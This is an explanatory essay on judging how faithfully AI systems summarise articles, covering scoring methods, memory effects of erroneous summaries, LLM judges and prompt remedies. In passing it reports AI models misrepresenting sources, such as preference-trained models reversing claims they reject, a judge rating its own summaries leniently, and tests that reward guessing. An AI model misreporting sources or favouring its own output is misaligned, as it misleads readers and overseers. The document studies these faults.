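Some faults matter more than others, so each needs a grade as well as a label. The EBU study's three grades (no issue, some issue, significant issue) are enough for most purposes.

In the lido summary, the two unattributed accusations against the council are significant errors. So is the omission of the point about a cheaper repair, because it changes what the writer seems to think. The closing line about a warning to every town is minor. A grade depends on what readers will do with the information, so the lost "may" is minor unless the date of the leak decides who has to pay for it.

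An experiment from September 2026 suggests that raters shouldn't score a fault more leniently on the assumption that an AI label will put readers on their guard. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed US adults a 25-second animated video of a red car that turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Some people saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the other one, then answered questions about the video.

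Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. In *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian account of the study, Khusainov (2026) reports that participants averaged 91.4% on the 11 other questions, so they hadn't forgotten the whole video. The main analysis covered 328 people.

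The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those whose summary named the wrong sign, 46.3% of the AI group and 43.4% of the transcriber group remembered the sign correctly. With perhaps 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but the AI label clearly didn't give strong protection against the error.

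A human summary with the same error would probably do the same damage. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) explains that the new study's design closely follows experiments that Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published in 1978, in which misleading information changed people's memory of the sign at a similar accident. Those earlier findings make the new result more believable.

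The researchers added the wrong sign by editing AI summaries, so the experiment measures how an error affects memory, not how often AI tools make one. In a separate part of the study, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise the two videos five times each, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. That is startling, but a test with only two short animations and one prompt can't establish a general error rate, least of all for written articles.

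### From a crash video to an article

PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. In each case, the AI was accurate for some participants and mixed in false details for others. Participants then judged whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article. The experiment applies more directly to people who read an article and later use a summary as a reminder. Most people who rely on a summary haven't read the article, so they have no memory of it to distort.

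According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, people who got the misleading versions also remembered less of the true information and were less confident about what they did recall. Each group had only 36 people, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. If the result holds, a false statement in a summary can also reduce the benefit readers get from its accurate ones.

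Like these participants, raters read an article and then a summary that may be wrong. A rater who scores from memory may misremember the summary's errors as part of the article. The ledger's paragraph numbers help because they let the rater check every match against the article, but active checking may not remove the effect entirely. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) found that active review only partly protected people from errors in AI-written police reports.

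The experiments don't show which kinds of fault readers remember best. A road sign is a small, concrete detail, while the faults that matter most in a feature concern motives and conclusions. There is some reason to expect readers to remember these longer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* cites fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the gist of something after they have forgotten exact details such as figures. A reader of the lido summary may forget the £90,000 within a week but remember that the council wanted to build flats. If two faults seem equally serious, the one that changes the gist should probably get the worse grade.

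### What even a faithful summary can cost

A reader may still learn less from a summary with perfect scores than from its sources. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, Melumad and Yun (2025) had people learn about a subject from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then write advice for someone else (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, PNAS Nexus).

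*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the designs. In one, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from ChatGPT or a Google search. Those who used ChatGPT might have received different information, so in another experiment, 1,979 people all received the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment kept the company and the search page the same by comparing Google's AI Overview with Google's ordinary results.

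Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter, more alike from one person to the next, and less likely to be adopted by others. Yun's explanation, in a statement from New Mexico State University (NMSU), is that searching makes people compare and combine sources, while with a summary, that work is already done.

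Links to the sources didn't fix this. In an experiment where ChatGPT's answers included web links, only about one in four participants clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

These experiments only partly apply to long articles, because the participants who did better had several websites to choose from and combine, whereas the reader of a feature follows one writer who has already done the combining. The effort of reading 6,000 words may produce the same benefit, but the experiments didn't test that. The participants were also paid a fee that didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and Hedrih points out that people with a real stake might behave differently. Some of the measures, such as how much people felt they had learned, were self-reported.

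Shallower learning shouldn't lower a summary's score, because it isn't a fault in any particular summary. But it matters when an editor or teacher decides whether a summary can replace an article, so a high coverage score isn't enough to make that decision.

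## Scoring with software, and what it misses

Scoring by hand is slow. Subbiah and colleagues, who had writers rate summaries of their own short stories, say it can take over an hour to read one story thoroughly and evaluate its summary. Anyone comparing several tools over hundreds of articles will want software to do some of the scoring.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which the researcher Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, compares a summary with a reference, meaning a summary of the same article by a person. It measures how much of the reference's wording also appears in the summary:

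ROUGE-N = N-word sequences in the reference that also appear in the summary ÷ all N-word sequences in the reference

If a sequence occurs more often in one text than in the other, the smaller count is the number of matches. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses two-word sequences. Scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the reference for the lido article contains "Sam Okoro says the council wanted the land for flats." Two summaries would score as follows.

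| Line in the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The council wanted the land for flats. | 7/10 | 6/9 |
| A former manager believes the authority was after the site for housing. | 3/10 | 0/9 |

The first line states an accusation as fact, yet it scores more than twice as high as the second, which attributes the claim. The formula gives "Sam Okoro says" the same weight as any other three words.

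ROUGE runs in a fraction of a second and needs no AI model, but somebody has to write the reference summaries. Papers still report it, mostly for comparison with older work.

BERTScore, from 2020, matches words by meaning, so "housing" can count as close to "flats". It doesn't do much better with certainty. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise or simplify 1,200 hospital documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". When a finding reached the new text, it kept its original level of certainty in 34% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, task and prompt. BERTScore was around 82% in every condition. Someone choosing a tool by BERTScore would have seen almost no difference between keeping a third of the certainty levels and keeping nearly two-thirds. (The rates are approximate, because software picked out the phrases and made some mistakes.)

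### Asking whether the article implies each sentence

An entailment model estimates how likely one text is to imply another, contradict it, or do neither. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small one to score 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials. The model compared each sentence of a summary with the trial record, and a sentence passed if the probability that the record implied it was above 0.5. The summary's score was the share of sentences that passed. This method doesn't need a human-written reference summary, and a small model can run on an ordinary computer.

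In principle, entailment is the right test. "He says it wanted the land for flats" doesn't imply that the council wanted the land, and "may have started" doesn't imply "started". A perfect entailment model would catch every lost attribution and hedge, but real ones make many mistakes. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, labelled 80 claims by hand and compared their labels with an entailment model's. The model's labels differed on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another. GPT-4o's differed on five when they simply asked it whether the source sentence supported the claim.

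Long articles cause a further problem, because many entailment models can't take in a whole feature at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe the usual solution. For each summary sentence, the software finds the K most similar sentences in the article, adds a few neighbouring sentences to each, and keeps the best result:

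score(sentence) = the highest of M(sentence, passage 1), …, M(sentence, passage K)

M is the score from whichever model does the comparing. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Because the software keeps only the highest score, one supporting passage outweighs any number of contradicting ones. A summary of the bypass essay that says "The bypass killed the high street" would match a sentence in the essay perfectly, and the writer's later rejection of the idea would not affect the score unless it fell within the same few sentences.

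Mujahid and colleagues tested six automatic measures by editing summaries in seven ways that should not affect their faithfulness, such as replacing words with synonyms or changing "rejected the plan" to "did not accept the plan". All six measures' scores changed after at least some of the edits. MiniCheck was the steadiest, but it still had trouble with equivalent negative wording, as in the second example, in summaries of court judgments. The measures were also less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the source, as broad statements in a summary often do. A small difference between two tools' scores may therefore come from phrasing alone.

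### Splitting the summary into claims

Most recent methods break the summary into small claims before checking it, an approach that a 2023 system called FActScore made popular. A language model lists the claims, and the same model or another one checks each against the source. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual formula:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

*CLATTER* (2025) applies a stricter rule. It instructs the model to break each claim into components and count the claim as supported only if the document implies all of them.

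Splitting a sentence and scoring each part helps to locate a fault. One sentence in the lido summary wrongly says that losing the pool "has hit older swimmers hardest" and then correctly reports what a local doctor says. A single score for the whole sentence can't show which half is wrong.

But a claim can lose its context when software separates it from the rest of its sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One earlier method turns this into several claims, including the bare statement that France has a population of 64.5 million. Metropolitansky and Larson mention a sentence that calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A careless split produces "Miller has been described as an architect".

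"She argues that" can disappear in the same way. The splitting prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) requires self-contained claims that each express "a single fact or assertion", with nouns in place of pronouns and no factual information left out. It doesn't mention speakers or hedges. Some models will keep them anyway, but a model following the prompt could reasonably output "The council wanted the land for flats". *MaxIM* uses the same prompt on the source text, so if the split removes Okoro's name from the article's claims, no later step can detect that it is missing from the summary.

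Liu and colleagues keep the context by attaching labelled qualifiers to a claim, such as its date, place or origin, and scoring each one separately. "According to Okoro" could be one such qualifier. On 157 ChatGPT-written biographies, their scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores, but a simpler method did nearly as well. Biographies contain few contested accusations, so the test shows little about attribution.

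Some systems also discard opinions before checking anything. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, removes statements that can't be verified. It also skips sentences whose meaning it can't determine, including those where a remark could be either a speaker's or the author's interpretation. This is sensible for fact-checking, Claimify's purpose, but the unverifiable remarks in a summary include most of the editorialising that a checker wants to find.

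### The lido summary again

Checked by hand, two of the seven statements in the lido summary were fully faithful. A software score depends on what the software counts and ignores.

| Method | Passes |
|---|---|
| Claims, ignoring source and certainty, with opinions discarded first | 6/6 (100%) |
| Claims, ignoring source and certainty | 6/7 (86%) |
| Whole sentences, ignoring source and certainty | 4/5 (80%) |
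| Claims, with the right source and certainty | 2/7 (29%) |
| Whole sentences, with the right source and certainty | 1/5 (20%) |

The difference between six and two comes from two accusations that lost Okoro's name and two claims that lost their hedges. A lenient claim checker passes all four because their content, such as the council's supposed motive and the frost of 2018, appears in the article. The hand check fails them because the article attributes or hedges them rather than stating them as fact. If someone restored Okoro's name and the hedges, the summary would still score 6/7 on the lenient check.

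All five scores measure precision, so they test only what the summary contains and ignore what it leaves out. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have tried to correct for this by setting a target number of facts or by comparing the summary with a list of facts it should contain. Either way, someone has to decide how many facts, or which ones, a summary needs. The hand-made ledger of claims already records that decision, so software can use it to estimate coverage.

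Claim scores also miss changes in order and tone. The four misleading bullets from the bypass essay would all pass, and the claim about the ducks' residents' association might pass too.

### A language model as judge

The simplest method is to ask a language model to judge the summary against the article. This takes one call, and the user can ask about anything, including jokes and order.

Models are better at recognising uncertainty than at preserving it. In Du and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash without special instructions kept the original level of uncertainty in 46% of the findings it included in its summaries. When they gave it short extracts and asked for the level directly, it was right 78% of the time. A model may therefore be able to catch an error it would make itself. Gemini was very good at recognising that a condition was definitely absent and worst at recognising "possible".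 Its score for "possible" rose from 67 to 76 out of 100 when they gave it several phrases together.

Belem and colleagues also found that comparison helps. Their judge, which compared pairs of sentences, had a correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus. Older software that rated each text separately did worse. It gave nearly everything a high score, so it barely distinguished "fairly sure" from "certain". It is therefore better for a checker to put the article's sentence beside the summary's and ask the model to compare them than to ask whether the summary is overconfident.

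An AI judge asked for a general quality score could mark a summary down for keeping the article's hedges, such as "may". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for wording that expressed uncertainty. Those models are old, and the study did not test summaries of articles, so the bias may not apply to newer judges or to summaries. The prompt should still say that hedges from the article are correct.

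Marked examples can also help a language model judge find errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that specialised detectors and language model judges both still had difficulty detecting unsupported content. The same project's judge, FaithJudge, is first given a few summaries of the same source in which people have marked the errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports much higher agreement with human labels than for a judge without examples. Someone comparing ten tools on one article could mark the errors in three summaries by hand and give those to the judge.

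There seems to be no similar test of whether judges notice a missing speaker.

### Thirty questions instead of one

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* replaces the single verdict with a checklist, in four steps:

1. A language model names five aspects of faithfulness and writes six questions about each. The same 30 questions then serve for every summary.
2. The judge answers each question about a summary with a score from 1 to 10.
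3. The software averages the six scores for each aspect.
4. A small neural network, trained on English summaries that people had labelled, turns the five averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

The questions cover much of what claim checkers miss. One is whether the summary omits "hedging language" and so overstates a conclusion. Others are whether it credits claims to the right people, reports a plan as something that has happened, invents a cause, or drops a condition that changes the meaning. Every fault in the lido summary falls under at least one question, but none of the questions covers jokes or tone.

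The main test on news used summaries of BBC articles in eight languages other than English. Accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of faithful summaries that the judge passed and the share of unfaithful ones that it caught, so guessing would score 50%. With Qwen3-235B as judge, the checklist scored 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a plain request and 72.0% for the best rival checklist. When Qwen weighed the 30 answers itself, without the trained network, it scored 74.3%. Most of the gain on news therefore came from asking the questions, which anyone can do.

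The gain from the checklist depends on which model acts as judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged about 74.5% accuracy with a plain request and 74.8% with the checklist. Even in the best of these results, roughly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

These figures also measure only the final verdict. The study did not compare the answers to individual questions with human answers, so it doesn't show that the hedge question detects missing hedges. A low score on that question is still a reason to check the article, but the summary may have dropped hedges even if the score is high.

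A plain request takes one model call per summary. The checklist also takes one if the judge answers all the questions together, or five if it handles each aspect separately, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The checklist needs rewording before reuse, because a high score means the summary is accurate on some questions and wrong on others.

### Comparing software with writers

For a text with a lot of subtext, the best available comparison is still *Reading Subtext* by Subbiah and colleagues, which correlated several automatic scores with the writers' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

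| Automatic score | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Claude as judge | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-2, with the story as reference | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore, with the story as reference | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| UniEval | not designed for it | 0.32 |
| FABLES, which checks claims | not designed for it | 0.29 |
| MiniCheck | not designed for it | 0.20 |
| AlignScore | not designed for it | −0.04 |

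A correlation of 0.37 means that GPT-4's scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in the writers' faithfulness ratings (0.37²). Counting shared word pairs matched those ratings almost as well as checking claims did.

The claim checker's averages are more worrying than its correlation. FABLES gave each model's summaries (GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2) an average score of 0.99, although the writers gave most of the summaries less than full marks for faithfulness and rated Llama 2's far lower than the others. The AI judges also gave full marks for faithfulness more often than the writers did. Claude gave them to 85% of summaries, compared with the writers' 27%, and GPT-4 gave them to 64% of its own summaries, compared with the writers' 44%.

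Today's models would probably do better than these older judges, but without a similar test, there is no more reason to trust a new judge on a personal essay than there was to trust the old ones.

### Human labels that are too kind

Developers usually validate a new checker by comparing it with human labels, but the labels can be wrong. In benchmarks, a summary normally counts as faithful only if every sentence is faithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people who give one label to a whole summary let it pass if most of it is right.

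In one study, five fairly small open models judged whether each sentence in the summaries from four well-known benchmarks was faithful to its source. Depending on the benchmark, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator checked a sample of 78 of those sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unfaithful. Software can therefore score well on such a benchmark by overlooking the occasional false sentence, as the human raters did, which is a problem for summaries of investigations because the false sentence may be the one that states the accusation.

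The most accurate model still disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences. If its mistakes were independent, even a 10% error rate would mean at least one wrong verdict in about half of all seven-sentence summaries.

### What the leaderboards measure

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported content, runs a public leaderboard for summaries. The version it introduced in late 2025 uses over 7,700 texts, some at least as long as a short book chapter, from fields including politics, medicine and sport. Each model summarises every text, and Vectara's detector scores each summary between 0 and 1. A score under 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning the summary contains something the text doesn't support.

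Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Rates generally rose with the length of the text. At least according to this detector, a more capable model isn't automatically a more faithful summariser. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a tool now.

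The leaderboard's prompt includes the instruction to "maintain the tone of the passage", but the published measures cover only hallucination rate, refusal rate and length, so models aren't penalized for changing the tone. The prompt also allows summaries of up to a fifth of the original length, or 1,200 words for a 6,000-word feature. That leaves far more room for names and hedges than the 150 words many readers get.

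Google DeepMind (2025) ranked 15 models on its FACTS Benchmark Suite that December. The overall score combines four benchmarks, one of which asks questions about pictures. The Grounding benchmark is the relevant one for summaries. It tests whether a model's answer is based only on the document it was given. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports accuracy with 95% intervals, so readers can see when a gap between two models could be due to chance. Neither leaderboard scores attribution, hedges or tone separately.

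### Dividing the work

Software is good at finding the relevant passage and doesn't get tired, but people are better at deciding what the passage means. A reasonable way to divide the work for a batch of summaries is as follows.

| Check | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations, names and figures | Searches the article for an exact match | Looks at anything without a match |
| Attribution | Shows the passage behind each statement and names who is speaking | Confirms every claim about motive, blame or character |
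| Certainty | Compares the two sentences side by side | Decides whether a lost hedge was doubt or politeness |
| Additions | Lists statements with no supporting passage | Separates harmless background from judgements |
| Coverage | Looks for each claim in the ledger | Chooses the claims that belong in the ledger |
| Jokes, order and the writer's conclusion | Suggests passages to look at | Reads the article and decides |

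The prompt for the judge should ask for evidence before a verdict. For each statement in the summary, it can ask the model to quote the relevant words from the article, identify who makes the claim there, and note whether it is presented as possible, likely or stated as fact, before deciding whether the summary matches. A text search can confirm that the quoted words are in the article. It's also safer to use a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the summary, given how GPT-4 scored its own output.

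A person also needs to check some of the summaries that the software passes. Suppose it flags 100 summaries out of 1,000. Reviewing only those will reveal the false alarms but not the faults the software missed. If the reviewer also scores 50 of the other 900, chosen at random, and finds serious faults in five, the software has probably missed around 90 seriously faulty summaries. With a sample that small, the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 190, but even 40 would be too many to rely on the software alone for an article that accuses someone.

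## How to get a more faithful summary

A better prompt or an extra step may prevent some faults in a summary, but which remedy works depends on the cause. Allowing more words should restore hedges that were left out to meet a word limit, but if training has made the model favor confident text, it may use the extra space to add more confident claims.

### Four possible causes

| Possible cause | Shown by experiment | Still conjecture |
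|---|---|---|
| Tight word limits | A limit can change how many errors judges find | That hedges go first because they are the cheapest words to cut |
| Learning from summaries of short news reports | – | The whole explanation |
| Training on human preferences | Raters mark down hedged answers, and this training can make summaries less faithful to claims the model has learned to reject | That it makes models drop an article's own hedges |
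| Tests that reward guessing | A model that declines to answer when unsure can lose accuracy points | That this affects summaries |

### Word limits and short news

A writer short of space can easily cut "may" or "she believes". But Belem and colleagues found that models also change how certain a claim sounds when they paraphrase a single sentence that doesn't need shortening. Wake and colleagues found that summaries of medical videos lost conversational hedges but gained formal ones, which cutting words alone wouldn't produce.

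People can write summaries that are both short and faithful. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from Chinese novels to EU laws. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, but raters still scored them higher for faithfulness.

In one test, summaries written to a word limit were judged unfaithful less often. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had older models summarise 100 Arabic texts, first with no limit and then in at most 50 words, and used five models as judges. The share of unfaithful verdicts fell from 7.2% to 5.0%. However, among the models tested both ways, the whole fall came from one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, which judged 13.4% of the unlimited summaries unfaithful and 2.2% of the short ones. The other four judges' average stayed at about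 5.8%. Shorter summaries also contain less that could be wrong, and the test didn't measure whether they kept the source's hedges.

It is plausible but unproven that models pick up bad habits from summaries of short news reports. Researchers' standard news collections focused on events and included little reported speech, but current assistants learn from a far wider range of text. To settle the question, someone would have to train otherwise identical models, some on summaries of news reports and others on summaries of features, and compare the results.

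### Training on human preferences

After a model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers. They often start by building a reward model, which learns to predict those choices and then scores the main model's answers. If people prefer confident answers, the main model will learn to write them.

There is good evidence that raters favour confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer assertively or cautiously. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and raters missed more errors in assertive answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked at people's recorded choices and found that people tended to reject answers containing words that weaken a claim, but didn't favour words that strengthen one.

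Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. Their accuracy in picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Reward models might treat a summary that says "Okoro thinks the leak may have started in 2018" differently, because it reports someone else's doubt rather than the answering model's own.

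Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents to test AI summaries. The documents in each pair were identical except for the main claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. The difference in how often a model summarised the two versions faithfully shows how much its own knowledge and training interfere. For Tulu 3 70B, an open model, the gap was 4.2 percentage points after training on example answers and 31.2 after training on preferences. On safety topics such as health misinformation, the preference-trained version often reported the opposite of what the document claimed, without any warning.

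The researchers also changed the preference data for a smaller model so that the faithful summary of a disputed document always won. Repeating the training cut the gap from 21.6 points to 10.7, which is strong evidence that the choice of winning answers matters.

When the researchers switched to 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the most common fault was adding doubt, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims", so these results don't show that preference training makes every summary more confident. With a plain request, the models were mostly faithful on moral and political questions, where they had no firm answer. In journalism, the danger is probably greatest when an article reports a false belief at length, as a profile of a conspiracy theorist would.

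People or software that choose summaries by overall quality can also reject the more careful one. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), ChatGPT compared pairs of summaries and preferred those from preference-trained models to those from a model tuned for factual consistency. The preferred summaries contained more detail, while the tuned model had left out details to reduce the risk of error.

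### Tests that reward guessing

Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, most of which give no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave even partial credit. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

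They propose telling the model that each mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The average value of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, for example, a mistake loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

The same researchers tested the incentive in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using 4,326 factual questions. They had four models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also its correct answers from 71% to 61%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore favour the version that never declined, even though it gave about three times as many wrong answers.

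The experiment used quiz questions, so applying its results to summaries is an inference. A summariser has the article to work from, and if the article says nobody knows why the dyers stayed healthy, the summary should say that too. But a model that developers have selected for always producing an answer might well supply an explanation instead.

Another part of the theory applies more directly to additions. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that, after only its initial training, a model's error rate on a given type of fact should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. Most minor figures in a feature article appear in very few training texts, if any. A prompt should therefore tell the model not to add background about them from memory.

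### Purpose, reader and length

The first remedy is to tell the model who will read the summary and why, because someone choosing which article to read needs different information from someone who will read only the summary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared a one-sentence request with detailed instructions suited to each kind of text, then tested two extra steps. The table shows how often raters preferred the human summary to the models', so lower figures mean the models did better.

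| Prompt | Human summary preferred for faithfulness | Human summary preferred for information |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 74% | 75% |
| Detailed instructions | 68% | 71% |
| Detailed instructions, listing the main claims first | 65% | 66% |
| Detailed instructions, then a second pass against the source | 64% | 69% |

Every step seems to help a little, but with only 120 source texts, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, raters preferred the human summary about two-thirds of the time. More instructions are not always better. In the test of council-meeting summaries for the Columbia Journalism Review, the short prompt "Give me a short summary of this document" got the highest accuracy ratings, ahead of a prompt with six questions.

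Specific instructions work better than a general request for accuracy, which increased overgeneralisation in one study. Zahraei and colleagues began every request with an explicit instruction to be faithful. The median gain was 8.8 percentage points, but five of the fifteen models got worse. One was Gemma 3 12B. Without the instruction, it had often reported a false claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned any added "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", so it discouraged the disclaimers too. A prompt should keep the model's comments out of the summary but let it add them separately.

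Allowing more length doesn't reliably help, as the longer council-meeting summaries showed. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) replaced a 100-word cap with a request for a length "proportional to the document's complexity", and in the one comparison it gives, word overlap fell from 0.358 to 0.275. The new prompt also changed the summary's purpose, so the change in length may not have caused the drop.

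*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* found that small models' long summaries also tend to become less faithful towards the end. For a feature, it seems sensible to allow about 200 words but limit the number of points, so that the extra space goes to names and hedges.

### Names, doubts and exact quotations

The prompt should also tell the model to name the person or group behind every opinion, accusation and claim about motive. Sorting statements by speaker improved the SUMREN system's results, which suggests that this instruction can help. A vague attribution such as "critics say" is acceptable only if the article is equally vague.

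Asking for a separate line on the author's doubts and tone helps keep them from being cut to meet the word limit. It also makes omissions easier to spot, because an empty line is easier to notice than a missing "perhaps". But the model may move every hedge into that line and leave the summary itself overconfident, so the prompt has to ask for hedges in both places. Instructions that included preserving certainty helped somewhat in Belem and colleagues' test.

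Exact quotation keeps the author's wording, including any hedges. Wake and colleagues also tested a method that extracted health-related sentences without rewording them. Given these sentences, the model judging the videos rated 9 of the 64 misleading ones as sound, compared with 32 when it was given the summaries. The result favours keeping the original wording, although the selections may simply have contained more text, and they still missed many relevant sentences.

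However, models don't always copy faithfully. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a nearly word-for-word copy of each document's conclusion, most of the open models treated accepted and rejected claims more equally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, with a gap of 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Anyone using a quotation should search for it in the article.

### Listing claims first and checking the draft

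In the test above, the claim-listing prompt asked the model for the three to five most important claims, with supporting evidence, before it wrote anything else. For a feature, each entry should also include who makes the claim and how certain it is, as in the claim ledger.

The list should record claims without assessing them. Zahraei and colleagues found that asking models to reason before summarising often made their summaries less faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 66.7% of the disputed documents after a plain request, but only 10.3% when it reasoned first. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment because it had started reasoning about whether the source was credible.

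In the second pass, the same model received the source and its own draft, looked for errors and omissions, and rewrote the draft. The researchers suspect that this improved faithfulness partly because the model dropped anything it was unsure about. A safer instruction is to correct each fault and delete a claim only if the article doesn't support it. A different model may also catch errors that the first one would repeat.

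Last, a person approves the summary. An editor who hasn't worked on the piece can check the names, hedges and links between claims, while the author can judge whether the summary preserves the jokes and the conclusion. Neither should approve it from memory, given what the Sacramento Bee's reporters missed in their own story.

### A complete prompt

This prompt combines the remedies. The tests above support some of its parts, but not the combination.

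> Summarise the article below in about 200 words for someone who won't read it and wants to know what the writer argues and how sure the writer is. First list up to ten main claims, including the conclusion and anything that limits or reverses it. For each, give the person who makes it, whether the article presents it as possible, likely or certain, and the words that support it. Don't assess whether the claims are true. Then write the summary from the list. Name whoever holds each opinion or makes each accusation. Keep every claim as certain, and as limited in scope, as it is in the article. Link events only where the article does. Don't add background about people or a closing message. Below the summary, add three labelled lines. Under "Doubts", state what the writer leaves open. Under "Tone", explain how to take the piece and identify any irony. Under "Key sentence", copy one important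 sentence exactly and name the speaker. If something in the article seems wrong or out of date, don't change the summary, but comment on it under "Not in the article".

For the second pass, the user can open a new chat, paste in the article and the draft, and add this:

You can make a summary more faithful by comparing it with the article one sentence at a time. For each sentence, you quote the passage behind it and list any change in who makes the claim, how certain it is or how it connects to the rest. You then correct only those changes, deleting a claim only if the article doesn't support it.

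### Before and after

Suppose an article contains this passage:

> Norvik Lines ended the Sunday ferry to the island of Hallin in May. The company says too few people used the boat. Greta Holm, who runs the shop, believes it wanted to sell the vessel. Bookings fell by a third last year, but the boat missed eleven Sundays with engine trouble, which may explain most of the fall. Nobody has asked the islanders how many would use a reliable ferry.

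A poor summary might read:

> Norvik Lines ended the Sunday ferry to Hallin in May because it wanted to sell the boat. Bookings had fallen by a third, showing that too few islanders used the service. The closure highlights the fragile future of island life.

A summary that follows the prompt might read:

> Norvik Lines ended the Sunday ferry to Hallin in May, saying too few people used it. Greta Holm, who runs the island's shop, believes the company wanted to sell the boat. Bookings fell by a third last year, but the writer is unconvinced by the company's explanation. The writer's key sentence is "But the boat missed eleven Sundays with engine trouble, and that may explain most of the fall." It is also unclear how many islanders would use a reliable ferry, because nobody has asked. The tone is dry, and the traffic light's rest is a joke about how quiet Sundays have become.

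Both versions are invented, so they aren't evidence of how any model performs. The second version's main paragraph is 59 words long, compared with 40 in the first. The extra words identify Holm, keep "may" and restore the writer's answer to the company.

### What publishers do, and what it costs

The Cronkite School's *A Field Report* catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. It lists summarising among the main uses of AI in newsrooms. Summaries and chatbots for readers were far more vulnerable to errors and damage to the publisher's reputation than tools that stayed inside the newsroom, which carried little public risk.

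Publishers use different safeguards. The Washington Post labels its AI podcasts, while Ars Technica bans AI summaries of anything its reporters attribute to a named source. Labels don't correct errors, and guardrails at the Daily Beast failed to stop one.

After the council-meeting test, Hilke Schellmann recommended in CJR that people write any summary longer than a couple of hundred words themselves and always check the facts in shorter AI summaries. She thinks long AI summaries should be used only for background research and never published.

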